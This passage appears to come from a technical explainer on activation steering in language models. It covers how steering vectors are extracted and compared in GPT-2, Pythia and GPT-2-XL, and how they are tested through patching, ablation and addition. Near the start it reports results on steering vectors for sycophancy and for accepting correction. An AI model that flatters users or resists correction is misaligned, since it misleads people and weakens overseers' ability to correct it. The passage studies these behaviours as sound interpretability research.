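Averaging does not remove a difference that has the same sign in every pair. In the three-coordinate example, we can add a second unmatched pair in which the positive text is shorter than the neutral one. Its difference is (3, 1, 2) − (0, 4, 0) = (3, −3, 2), and averaging this with the earlier (3, 3, 2) gives (3, 0, 2). The length difference cancels, but the topic difference remains because both positive texts are about films and neither neutral text is. The cosine similarity with sentiment rises from 0.64 to 0.83, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not raise it further.

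Panickssery and colleagues used 290 to 1,000 questions for each of seven behaviours. Their main result is that the vectors change the model's answers in both directions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepted correction or change was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it.

The paper describes the steering as consistent for all seven behaviours, but its figures for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, do not support this. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60. In the smaller model, adding the vector lowered it from 0.69 to 0.62. A shortage of pairs is unlikely to be the reason, since sycophancy had 1,000. On open-ended questions, the vector did work as intended in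 the smaller model, raising GPT-4's average rating of sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10.

### Four ways to combine the activations

The mean difference needs labels that say which texts have the concept. The first principal component does not. It is the unit direction along which all the activations, taken together, vary most:

u = the unit vector that maximises Σᵢ (u · (xᵢ − m))²,

where m is the mean of all activations. This assumes that the concept causes more variation than anything else in the texts. Its sign is arbitrary, so a researcher still needs a few labelled examples to tell which end is positive.

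Two-means clustering also works without labels. It looks for two centres, c₁ and c₂, that minimise the squared distance from each activation to the nearer centre:

Σᵢ min(‖xᵢ − c₁‖², ‖xᵢ − c₂‖²).

The direction is c₁ − c₂, rescaled to length one. This assumes that the activations form two groups, one where the concept is present and one where it is absent.

A logistic-regression probe uses the labels to predict the concept from the activation x:

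P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))).

Training sets the weights w and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The direction is w rescaled to length one. The probe models the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P), as a linear function of the activation. It can overfit badly because, in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, some linear rule can almost always fit any labelling of up to 769 texts perfectly, even a random one. The probe should therefore be judged only by its accuracy on texts that weren't used in training.

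These methods can produce different directions. In an example with four film reviews, the positive reviews are at (3, 5, 2) and (3, −5, 2), and the negative ones are at (−3, 5, 2) and (−3, −5, 2). The first coordinate represents sentiment and the second represents length, so length varies more than sentiment but is uncorrelated with it.

| Method | What it assumes | Direction for the four reviews |
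|---|---|---|
| One pair | The two prompts match in everything else | Sentiment if they match in length; otherwise mostly length |
| Mean difference | Everything else is the same on average in both groups | Sentiment |
| First principal component | The concept varies more than anything else | Length |
| Two-means clustering | The concept divides the activations into two groups | Length |
| Logistic regression | The log-odds of the concept are linear in the activation | Sentiment |

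In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that several of these methods gave similar directions for sentiment. This agreement is evidence that the directions aren't a product of noise, but it is weaker evidence against confounds, because all the methods use the same texts. If every positive review were long and every negative one short, the directions from all five methods in the table would partly reflect length.

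Even with good texts, a probe's direction can differ from the mean difference, and so can the directions from methods that adjust the mean difference for covariance. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. A probe will subtract the second coordinate from the first to remove the noise. The mean difference is zero in the second coordinate because the two groups have the same average there.

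### Mean-centring when there is no opposite

Fantasy stories have no opposite, and simply averaging their activations gives a poor steering vector because GPT-2's activations share a large offset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, model the activation for text i as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ,

where f is the direction for the concept, αᵢ its strength, b the offset and vᵢ whatever else is particular to the text. If the vᵢ average out to zero, the mean over the target texts is αf + b, with α the average strength. Jorgensen and colleagues estimate b as the mean activation over a sample of ordinary training text and subtract it.

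One test of centring used fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories written by GPT-3.5. To see what each vector encodes, it was multiplied by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. At layer 29 of GPT-2-XL, the uncentred averages for all three genres had the same five highest-scoring tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the top tokens included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

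The centred vectors also steered better. In GPT-2 small, they made story continuations use more words typical of the target genre and fewer typical of the original genre. In a test on toxic comments, a centred average of affectionate text produced less toxic and more positive continuations than the uncentred average, and did slightly better than the "Love" minus "Hate" vector.

Centring produced its clearest numerical gain in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where the vectors were used to trigger tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating from English to French. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without it. Centring did not help at every layer. The size of the shared offset at a layer did not predict how much centring helped there, so removing the offset may not fully explain the gain.

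The weak point is the assumption that everything besides the concept averages out. All the stories were short and came from GPT-3.5, while the 200 ordinary texts came from the web, so the centred fantasy vector should also contain the difference between a short GPT-3.5 story and a web page. There are signs that it does. At layer 1 of GPT-2-XL, the tokens it suppresses most include "Advertisement" and "News", and the science-fiction vector suppresses "Opinion" and "Reuters". None of these is an opposite of its genre. Subtracting the average of the three genres' means would remove whatever all the stories have in common.

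### Removing confounds

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) start from this kind of subtraction. They take the mean activation for a concept and subtract the grand mean, the average of the means for all the concepts in the collection. To test how a topic confound affects this vector, they sorted the texts for ten concepts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single topic.

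With the skewed training set, the vector pointed mostly along the planted topic's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Its steering score, which combines the concept's strength, fluency and adherence to the instruction on a scale from 0 to 2, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues used the topic labels to remove the topic direction, the score recovered to 0.583, so the topic seems to have caused the drop.

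Their method tries to remove such directions without knowing what they are. For each concept c, they compute the scatter matrix

S_c = the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over the concept's texts,

where μ is the grand mean. For any unit direction w, the number wᵀS_c w is the average squared projection of those texts onto w, so it is large if they spread out along w or lie far from the grand mean. For a target concept t, they then form

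A = S_t − r · (the average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r sets how heavily the other concepts count. They keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions along which the target's texts stand out most from the rest. The steering vector is the projection of the original difference onto the space that these directions span.

With the skewed training set, the corrected vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the planted topic, and its steering score fell by 12%, to 0.543. The method works because other concepts' texts vary along the confounded direction, so it can't detect a confound that only the target's texts exhibit. For example, if all the texts for cheerfulness were long and all other texts equally short, the method would treat length as part of cheerfulness.

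Xenos and colleagues also compared the method with six other steering methods on three newer models and four benchmarks, and it scored highest in all 12 combinations. Part of its lead came from tuning k and r for each concept. On the benchmark that supplied the ten concepts, the score in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.78 with tuning and 0.61 with fixed values. Prompting the model to include the concept, without steering, scored 0.97.

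Wang and colleagues try to prevent confounds earlier, by generating matched prompts automatically. In each prompt, the model must guess a word from a list of clues. For steering from "treasury" to "bank", both lists contain "money" and "finance", but the "bank" list adds "teller" and "account" while the "treasury" list adds "bonds" and "reserve". GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and filtering leaves about 130. The filters remove lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.

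Another filter rejects the lists if a logistic-regression probe trained to tell the two kinds apart has an AUROC below 0.70. This gives limited protection, because a probe can also succeed by using a confound. The probe also uses the model's final layer, whereas the steering was at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 8 of Qwen-2.5-7B.

GPT-4o rated how clearly each of the Llama model's completions moved toward the target word, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.28 for sentences that suited the target word, 0.66 for sentences that suited the source word and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. A vector of the same length made from the two words' embeddings scored 0.43 on the sentences that suited the target word. The clue lists therefore supply more than the identity of the words, but we can't tell from this comparison how much matching the lists contributes. Vectors from unmatched clue lists would be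 a better baseline for measuring that contribution.

### Vectors found by gradient descent

A steering vector need not come from activations at all. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, started with a random vector z, added it inside GPT-2 small and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model produced a chosen sentence. The model's weights stayed fixed. For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, the method looks for the z that maximises

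Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z).

The method assumes only that some vector can produce the target sentence and that gradient descent can find it. BLEU scores the results by measuring the overlap in short runs of words, with 100 for an exact match. Adding the vector at the first position of layer 6 gave a score of 99.8. Adding it to the embeddings at every position gave 34, and adding it just before the unembedding gave 6.7. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to vectors that reproduced the sentence exactly.

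To change sentiment, they again needed a contrast, so they found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to a new review's vector was meant to reverse its sentiment. With a coefficient of 1.0, "the desserts were very bland" did not change, but with 1.5, "bland" became "tasty". From positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" became a repetitive string about bitterness at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0.

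The results were comparable to those of an earlier system trained on labelled reviews, and even ten examples per class gave competitive results. Methods borrowed from machine translation did much better, although they trained directly on the reviews. Looking back in *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), Subramani writes that this one direction can reliably reverse sentiment. The 2022 paper reports more limited success, with frequent repetition at high coefficients and weaker results when changing positive sentiment to negative.

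Subramani also notes that later work on steering toward concepts mostly uses activations directly. One reason is probably that this takes less computation. The optimised method needs a separate gradient descent run for every sentence, while a mean difference needs only one forward pass per text.

The two kinds of average also mean different things. A mean difference of activations describes how GPT-2 responds to positive and negative text, whereas an average of optimised vectors describes what someone would have to add to make GPT-2 write such text. The model may never produce similar vectors on its own. In an earlier experiment that Subramani recounts, an optimised vector could make an LSTM, an older type of language model, produce nearly perfect copies of random token sequences up to 28 tokens long. Such sequences express no concept, so the model is unlikely to have had a direction for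 each of them. The Yelp difference is better evidence of something that GPT-2 learned, because it also worked on reviews that were not used to find it.

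## Testing a sentiment direction by reading, swapping and removing it

When extraction methods agree, they have found the same thing in the same texts, but it may not be sentiment, and the model may not rely on it. To test both points, Tigges and colleagues read their directions on new text, swapped components between prompts, removed components, and added a direction while the model generated text. Their results come from several models. The main reading tests, a nine-head circuit and the steering test come from GPT-2 small, while the numbers for real film reviews come from Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-2.8b, two EleutherAI models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

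### Five directions from 55 adjectives

All the training prompts follow the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". Tigges and colleagues use 55 adjectives to find the directions, 30 more to test them, and eight verbs. To score the model's answer, they subtract the average logit of five negative words, such as "terrible" and "awful", from the average logit of five positive words, such as "great" and "perfect".

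The directions come from the activations at the adjective. GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens, and the words before the adjective never change, so the activation there depends on the adjective alone. The training set therefore contains only 55 different activations per layer. With so few points in 768 dimensions, success on the training adjectives would be very weak evidence, so the directions have to be tested on other words and texts.

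Four of the five methods are the mean difference, two-means clustering (k-means with two clusters), logistic regression and the first principal component. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations between a positive and a negative prompt changes the model's answer most. The other four methods fit a direction to the activations alone, while DAS also depends on how the later layers respond to them.

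In GPT-2 small's first layer, the mean difference and the logistic-regression direction had a cosine similarity of 99.1%. The least similar pair, k-means and DAS, had a similarity of 72.6%, an angle of 43 degrees. A random direction had a similarity of at most 2.4% with any of the five directions, about what chance produces in 768 dimensions. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the five are noisy approximations of one direction.

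The 99.1% agreement between the mean difference and logistic regression is limited evidence. With a strong penalty on large weights, logistic regression gives almost exactly the mean difference, so the two methods can agree on any concept. The 86.9% agreement between the mean difference and DAS is better evidence because DAS optimises its direction for the effect on the model's output. However, all ten answer words are also among the training adjectives, so the directions come partly from the same words that are scored in the toy test.

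### Reading new words and ordinary text

The simplest reading test uses words that were not used to find the direction. In GPT-2 small, k-means directions found from the training adjectives correctly classified all the test adjectives up to layer 9, and all the test verbs from layer 1 to layer 11. The accuracies are all multiples of one twelfth, so each test may have used only a dozen words. A harder test used sentences in which an adverb showed whether a traveller walked somewhere in a cheerful or gloomy manner. Accuracy on the adverbs was 50% at the start of the network, peaked at 84.2% at layer 6 and fell to 65.8% by layer 8.

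At layer 12, accuracy dropped to 33.3% on adjectives and 58.3% on verbs. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three coordinates dominate the distances between activations at that layer, so two-means clustering may have split the adjectives along one of those coordinates instead of by sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues tested the k-means direction on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data. They projected the tokens' activations in GPT-2 small's first layer onto the direction, divided the range of projections into 20 equal intervals and sampled 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 labelled each sampled token as positive, negative or neutral, using about 20 tokens of context. Negative labels dominated at one end and positive labels at the other, with a wide neutral region between.

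They also measured how often the label matched the direction among the top and bottom 0.1% of projections. The table gives these figures and the results of a test on negation, all from GPT-2 small.

| Direction | Correct at the extremes | Negated words that changed sign | Median size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 78% | 96% | 69% |
| First principal component | 81% | 78% | 44% |
| Mean difference | 80% | 89% | 45% |
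| Logistic regression | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 86% | 96% | 107% |

The accuracies of 78% to 89% apply to one token in 500. They show that a very high or very low projection usually belongs to an emotional word, but they don't give an AUROC for ordinary text. GPT-4's labels are also uncertain because humans checked them only cursorily.

Logistic regression beat the mean difference by nine percentage points, although the two directions are only 8 degrees apart. Small samples may explain the gap, but so may a large offset shared by activations in the residual stream. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.991 differ by a vector of length 0.13, so their projections of the same activation can differ by up to 13% of its length. If the shared offset is large, that difference could exceed the whole contribution of sentiment.

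The negation test checks whether the direction tracks more than a word's usual tone. In "You never fail", the word "fail" is negative but the sentence is not. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 such examples and compared the negated word's projection onto the direction at layers 1 and 10. With the k-means direction, the projection changed sign in 26 of the 27 examples (96%). They measured the changes relative to the mean activation, which removes any shift common to all words. Matched sentences such as "You always fail" would be a better control, because they would show whether "fail" drifts toward positive even without a negation.

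Individual feed-forward neurons show part of the mechanism. A few in GPT-2 small write to the residual stream along vectors that align with the sentiment direction, or its opposite, much more closely than other neurons' vectors do. One in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". (Labels for neurons and attention heads count layers from 0, so layer 3 is the fourth block.) Another in layer 5 activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and one in layer 6 activates on "but" after "not bad".

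Tigges and colleagues traced the "hesitate" neuron's input by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Most of the difference came from one attention head in layer 1, two heads in layer 3 and a few neurons in layer 2. The layer 1 head attends from "hesitate" to the previous word when that word is "not", but doesn't when it is "always". Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, but the examples suggest how an earlier "not" could change the sentiment stored at a later word.

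### How to swap or remove one component

Reading tests leave open whether later layers use the direction. Directional patching tests this by changing one component of the activation and leaving the rest alone:

1. Run the model on a prompt, such as a negative review, and save its activation at the chosen layer and position.
2. Run the model on a matching positive review as far as the same layer and position.
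3. Remove the positive activation's component along the direction and put in the negative one.
4. Let the model finish, and measure how far its answer has moved toward the answer for the negative review.

If x is the positive activation, x̃ the negative one and d the unit direction, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x · d)d + (x̃ · d)d.

Directional ablation uses the same formula with a fixed number m in place of x̃ · d. Setting m to zero removes the component along d, while setting it to the average projection over many texts removes only this text's difference from that average.

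Suppose the first coordinate of a stream is sentiment and the second is length. A positive review is at (3, 1) and a negative one of the same length is at (−3, 1). Our direction, (0.8, 0.6), is slightly wrong and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with true sentiment. The two projections are 3 and −1.8, so patching the positive review subtracts 4.8 times the direction and gives (−0.84, −1.88). This moves sentiment 64% of the way to −3 and also changes length from 1 to −1.88, although both reviews have the same length.

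The 64% is the square of 0.8. When two prompts differ only in the concept, swapping along a direction with cosine similarity c to that difference moves the concept by c² of the distance. The first coordinate changes sign if c² is above one half. A direction with a similarity of 0.7 would move sentiment by 49%, to 0.06, which leaves the review barely positive. Small errors in a direction can therefore greatly change how many answers flip.

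### From toy reviews to real ones

Tigges and colleagues ran their main patching tests on Pythia-1.4b. Besides the toy prompts with held-out adjectives, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. They kept only the phrases that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly, which excluded 17%, and matched positive and negative phrases with the same number of tokens to form 460 pairs. Each prompt ended with "Review Sentiment:", and the score was the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative".

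The "shift" in the table is how far, on average, the logit difference moved from one prompt's value toward the other's. A "flip" means the preferred answer changed. Each figure is a direction's best result at any single layer of Pythia-1.4b.

| Direction | Toy shift | Toy flips | Treebank shift | Treebank flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
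| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The random directions had almost no effect, so Pythia-1.4b responds specifically to the sentiment directions. But the mean difference, which shifted the toy answers by 73.9%, flipped only 17.4% of the Treebank pairs (about 80 of 460), while DAS flipped 53.5%. Someone who tested the mean difference only on the toy prompts would greatly overestimate how much of the model's response to real reviews depends on it.

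Counting flipped answers also exaggerates DAS's advantage. From the toy prompts to the Treebank, DAS kept 43% of its average shift and the mean difference kept 37%, so the two lost about the same proportion. But an answer usually flips only when the shift passes 50%. DAS averaged 47.0% on the Treebank, close enough to 50% that about half the pairs flipped. The mean difference averaged 27.5%, and most pairs fell well short of 50%.

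Describing the activations is still different from affecting the answer. The mean difference is the direction along which positive and negative adjectives differ on average, but Pythia-1.4b's later layers apparently respond more to a somewhat different direction. DAS found a direction that affects the answer more by optimising for that effect. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that this also gives DAS more opportunity to exploit effects that play no part in the model's normal computation, but its success on unseen reviews makes pure overfitting unlikely.

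Even DAS failed on nearly half the real pairs. This may be partly because reviews of equal length can have their emotional words in different positions, so a swap can give a strongly negative value to a word like "the". Real reviews may also express more specific kinds of sentiment than the toy template can reveal.

On the Treebank, the proportion of flips fell from 53.5% when DAS swapped one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. It should have risen if sentiment needed several dimensions. GPT-2 small showed a similar pattern on another test, where extra dimensions improved the fit to the training prompts but not the results on a different kind of prompt. This suggests that one dimension captures most of what DAS can learn about sentiment in general from the toy prompts.

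Patching cannot be used to determine whether sentiment is one direction running from negative to positive or two separate directions, one for each, because both descriptions cover the same plane. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotional words of either kind. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y points to positive words and x − y to negative ones. Adding and subtracting the positive and negative directions recovers x and y.

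### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues also looked for the attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry sentiment from the adjective to the answer. They used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. If replacing the signal from head A to head B changes the answer, then B relies on A. They started with the heads that most affect the final logits, worked backwards, and found a circuit of nine heads.

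| Heads | Where they write | What they mainly read |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | The second "movie" | The adjective and verb |
| 8.5, 9.10 | The last token, "is" | The second "movie" |
| 9.2 | The last token, "is" | The adjective, verb and second "movie" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | The last token, "is" | The adjective and verb |

Sentiment reaches the end of the prompt by two routes. Some heads read it directly from "horrible" and "hated", while others read it from "movie", a neutral word where earlier heads have collected it. The second route appears to be minor in GPT-2 small. Replacing the signals that heads 7.1 and 7.5 (layer 7, heads 1 and 5) send along it shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%, respectively.

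The circuit allows the best test of whether GPT-2 small uses the sentiment direction. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb in every dimension flipped 97% of answers and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the component along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%, so one dimension out of 768 accounts for nearly three quarters of the full patch's reduction.

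That is good evidence that the model uses the direction, at least for this template. But the direction leaves something out, because the other dimensions were needed to flip most of the remaining answers. Those dimensions might hold a second component of sentiment, or details of particular adjectives that make "terrible" a more natural conclusion than "bad". The circuit is also incomplete, because the search focused on attention heads and largely left out the feed-forward layers.

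### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues use the term "summarization motif" for the collection of information at a neutral token. They needed a harder task to study it, and Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do the task. In each story, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous".

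Several attention heads that mattered for the answer attended mainly to the comma after a phrase such as "John hates parties". To measure how much the comma contributed, Tigges and colleagues fixed the attention patterns, so that the model could not attend elsewhere, and swapped activations between stories with opposite preferences. Swapping the phrases and commas together reduced the logit difference by 75%. Swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as swapping only the phrases (38%).

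Punctuation mattered more when more text separated the preferences from the question. With no extra text, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them. With 18 irrelevant tokens after each preference, the ratio was 0.92, and with 22 it was 1.15. This result also comes from Pythia-2.8b, and the longest insertion was shorter than many sentences, so it is only weak evidence about long documents.

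The test on real reviews used Treebank examples that contain at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classifies correctly, so accuracy before any intervention was 100%. Ablating the DAS direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Ablating the DAS direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points.

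The paper's figures of 76% and 36% are these losses as shares of the model's accuracy above chance. Guessing would get 50% right, so the model had 50 points to lose. It lost 38 of them when the direction was removed everywhere and 18 when it was removed at commas. The commas therefore account for 47% of the loss, which the paper describes as nearly half. They account for a smaller share of the drop in logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18%, a quarter as much, when it was removed at commas. Accuracy depends on the sign of the logit difference, so a modest reduction can change many close decisions.

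In a related test, they replaced the entire activation at every comma with the average comma activation. Accuracy fell by 19 points, barely more than the 18-point drop from removing only the sentiment direction. So nearly all the information at the commas that helped Pythia-2.8b classify the reviews was probably along that direction.

GPT-2 also seems to collect other kinds of information at punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested question answering by setting the activations at chosen tokens to zero. From layer 7 to layer 11, GPT-2 still performed well when only full stops, question marks and a few other tokens kept their activations. Setting only the activations at full stops and question marks to zero made it perform very badly.

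The same test gave weaker results in newer models. Punctuation was sufficient only in the first and last layers of a DeepSeek model. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient only at layers 12, 15 and 17, and it wasn't necessary at any of them. Zeroing an activation is a cruder change than swapping one component, and a badly damaged GPT-2 might fail for reasons unrelated to stored information. This objection is weaker for the sufficiency tests, because the model kept working with most of the text erased.

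### Adding the direction

Tigges and colleagues also used the direction for activation addition in GPT-2 small. They gave the model a glowing film review ending "I thought the movie was just very" and added negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the first layer during each forward pass. GPT-4 then labelled the completions. More negative coefficients produced completions with more negative sentiment, and at −17 the completions were extremely negative but still fairly coherent.

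We can estimate the strength of this intervention by comparing the length of the added vector with that of the stream. After the first block of GPT-2 small, the stream's entries have a standard deviation of about 2, so its length is roughly 55. If the direction had length one, a coefficient of −17 added a vector about 31% as long as the stream. Adding this vector to an activation perpendicular to the direction would give the activation a cosine similarity of −0.29 with the direction. This is about as strong as the setting at which Aparin and Gaintseva found a modest rise in perplexity in newer models, and much weaker than the anger vector in GPT-2-XL.

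The gradual change suggests that the intervention didn't simply break the model, which would more likely cause a sudden collapse into nonsense. But the sweep used only one prompt and lacked a comparison with a random vector of the same length. The case for a causal role in GPT-2 small therefore depends more on the circuit test, which replaces one value with another that the model itself produced.

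### The sentiment of words and the sentiment of sentences

The direction might still represent emotional vocabulary instead of what a sentence means. It comes from single adjectives in a fixed context, and most of the reading tests in GPT-2 small use its first layer, where the model has combined little information across words. The negation examples are evidence against this explanation, as is the finding that directions transferred best from toy prompts to the Treebank near the middle of the network. If sentiment were just a property of the token embeddings, we might expect the first layer to work best.

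Later research on GPT-2 has studied how the model combines sentiment words with their context, but has not repeated the tests on the same direction. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, swapped whole activations between contrasting sentences at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Hatua measured the change in sentiment with a linear probe on the final layer, which had 95% accuracy on held-out sentences. Swapping a positive word's activation with a negative one's had the most effect in layers 0 to 3, and the effect there hardly depended on the rest of the sentence.

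Hatua used 8,000 pairs of sentences to test changes of context such as negation, sarcasm and intensifiers. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39%, and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. Hatua had expected context to matter most in the middle layers, but concludes that GPT-2 detects emotional words in early layers and adjusts for context in late ones.

The method could produce much of this pattern by itself. Swapping the activation at a word in layer 0 is almost the same as swapping the word, so it should have a large effect wherever the model detects sentiment. The late layers are closest to the probe, so changes there affect its score most directly. The probe also measures what is readable at the end of GPT-2, not which words the model would write. The reporting is also inconsistent, with 14 context types in one place and 15 in another, and conditional statements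 listed among both the early and the late types.

A different approach to negation also points to the middle of the network. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and compared the log-probability that GPT-2 small gives to the same target word in each:

score = log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated).

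They replaced the output of individual attention heads on the negated sentence with their output on the affirmative one. The most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0, especially head 11 of layer 5 and head 4 of layer 4. Disabling the most influential heads changed the score for all five forms of negation tested, including "never" and "can't", while disabling random heads had little effect.

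GPT-2 small clearly responded to the word "not" in sentences about capital cities. Its average score of 2.04 on these sentences means that the target was typically 7.7 times as probable without the negation. Al Mofael and colleagues treat a positive score as a failure to understand negation, and by this standard the model failed on every sentence about capitals. That interpretation is doubtful, because a model that understands negation should give "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which produces a positive score.

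This ambiguity also makes the effect of disabling the heads hard to interpret. Disabling them raised the score on the constructed sentences. The paper describes this as weaker sensitivity to negation, but it could equally mean that GPT-2 distinguished the two sentences more. On 360 pairs from a separate benchmark, the score fell slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The experiments support the modest claim that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 influence how negation changes the next word.

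The conflict over which layers handle negation may be smaller than it appears, because the three studies measured different stages. Tigges and colleagues followed the projection at the negated word itself, Al Mofael and colleagues changed attention outputs at the last token before the target, and Hatua scored the final layer. GPT-2 small could reverse the sentiment of "fail" in its early and middle layers, then use later heads to move the result to the end of the prompt, and only after that would a final probe detect it. To test this, someone could patch the sentiment direction at the negated word, one layer at a time, and record when the later heads and the answer change.

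## Adding a vector to change the topic and tone of GPT-2-XL's text

The steering test in GPT-2 small used a single direction, fitted to dozens of adjectives, on one film-review prompt. Turner and colleagues built each of their vectors from only two prompts. In GPT-2-XL they tried vectors for weddings, love, anger, conspiracy theories and several other things. The wedding vector is by far the best measured. For tone, most of the evidence from GPT-2-XL is sample texts, and the sentiment scores come from two other models.

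### The algorithm

The user chooses a contrast pair, a layer l and a coefficient c, and then writes an ordinary prompt for the model to continue. The method has six steps:

1. Add spaces to the end of the shorter contrast prompt until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each contrast prompt and save the residual stream just before layer l, at every position.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first.
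4. Multiply the differences by c.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt up to layer l, and add the first difference to the first position, the second to the second position, and so on.
6. Let the remaining layers finish, and generate text as usual.

At each position i that the vector covers, step 5 changes the stream from xᵢ to

xᵢ + c · (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ),

where h₊ᵢ and h₋ᵢ are the saved activations for the two contrast prompts. Layers count from 0 here, so the stream at layer 6 has passed through six blocks.

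In the "Love" minus "Hate" vector for the prompt "I hate you because", "Love" needs a space after it to line up with "Hate", which GPT-2 splits into two tokens.

| Position | User's prompt | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | End-of-text token | End-of-text token | End-of-text token |
| 1 | I | Love | H |
| 2 | hate | Space | ate |
| 3 | you | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 | because | Nothing | Nothing |

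The word "hate" is at the second position in the prompt. With a coefficient of 5, the added vector may be several times as long as the residual stream vector there, as the anger vector would be at that strength. LayerNorm would then shrink the information about "hate" to a fraction of its usual size. The steered text may be kinder partly because the model can barely detect the hostile word. That can't be the whole explanation, since losing the word should make the text neutral, and the published continuations are affectionate.

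### Why the text stays coherent

GPT-2-XL predicts the first new token from the stream at the last position of the prompt, here "because". As with the anger vector, the method adds nothing at that position, so the steering vector reaches it only through attention. An attention head's output at position t is

Σⱼ aₜⱼ · W · LayerNorm(xⱼ),

summed over all positions j up to t, where W is a learned matrix and the weights aₜⱼ add up to 1. If a head at "because" gives 20% of its attention to the two steered positions, the other 80% goes to positions that the vector has changed only indirectly or not at all. The head then adds its output to a stream that is otherwise intact.

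Each generated token can attend to the steered positions in the same way. The program normally saves the attention keys and values from earlier positions, so a vector added once keeps affecting the text.

Turner and colleagues found that adding the vector at later positions steers more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably breaks the syntax. In one test with a wedding vector, completions averaged 0.70 wedding words when the vector was at the front of the prompt, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. The text was coherent except when the vector was at the end. With the vector at the end of "I went up to my friend and said", the five most probable next tokens were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". None of these makes sense after "said", but all could follow "wedding", so the model was apparently continuing the inserted word instead of the sentence.

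### How often GPT-2-XL writes about weddings

The main wedding vector is " weddings" minus a space. To find the best layer, Turner and colleagues added it with a coefficient of 1 at each layer in turn and generated 200 completions of "I went up to my friend and said", each 40 tokens long. They counted a completion as a success if it contained any of nine words, such as "wedding", "married", "bride" or "honeymoon". The vector already worked at the first layer and was most effective at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering. It became less effective at later layers.

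The sampling settings probably made this contrast larger. The program used top-p sampling with a value of 0.3, so it chose only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them to make up 30% of the probability. Suppose steering raises the probability of "wedding" sevenfold, from 5% to 35%, and makes it the most probable next token. The sampler may never choose it at 5%, because more probable tokens already fill the 30%, but will always choose it at 35%, because it fills the 30% by itself.

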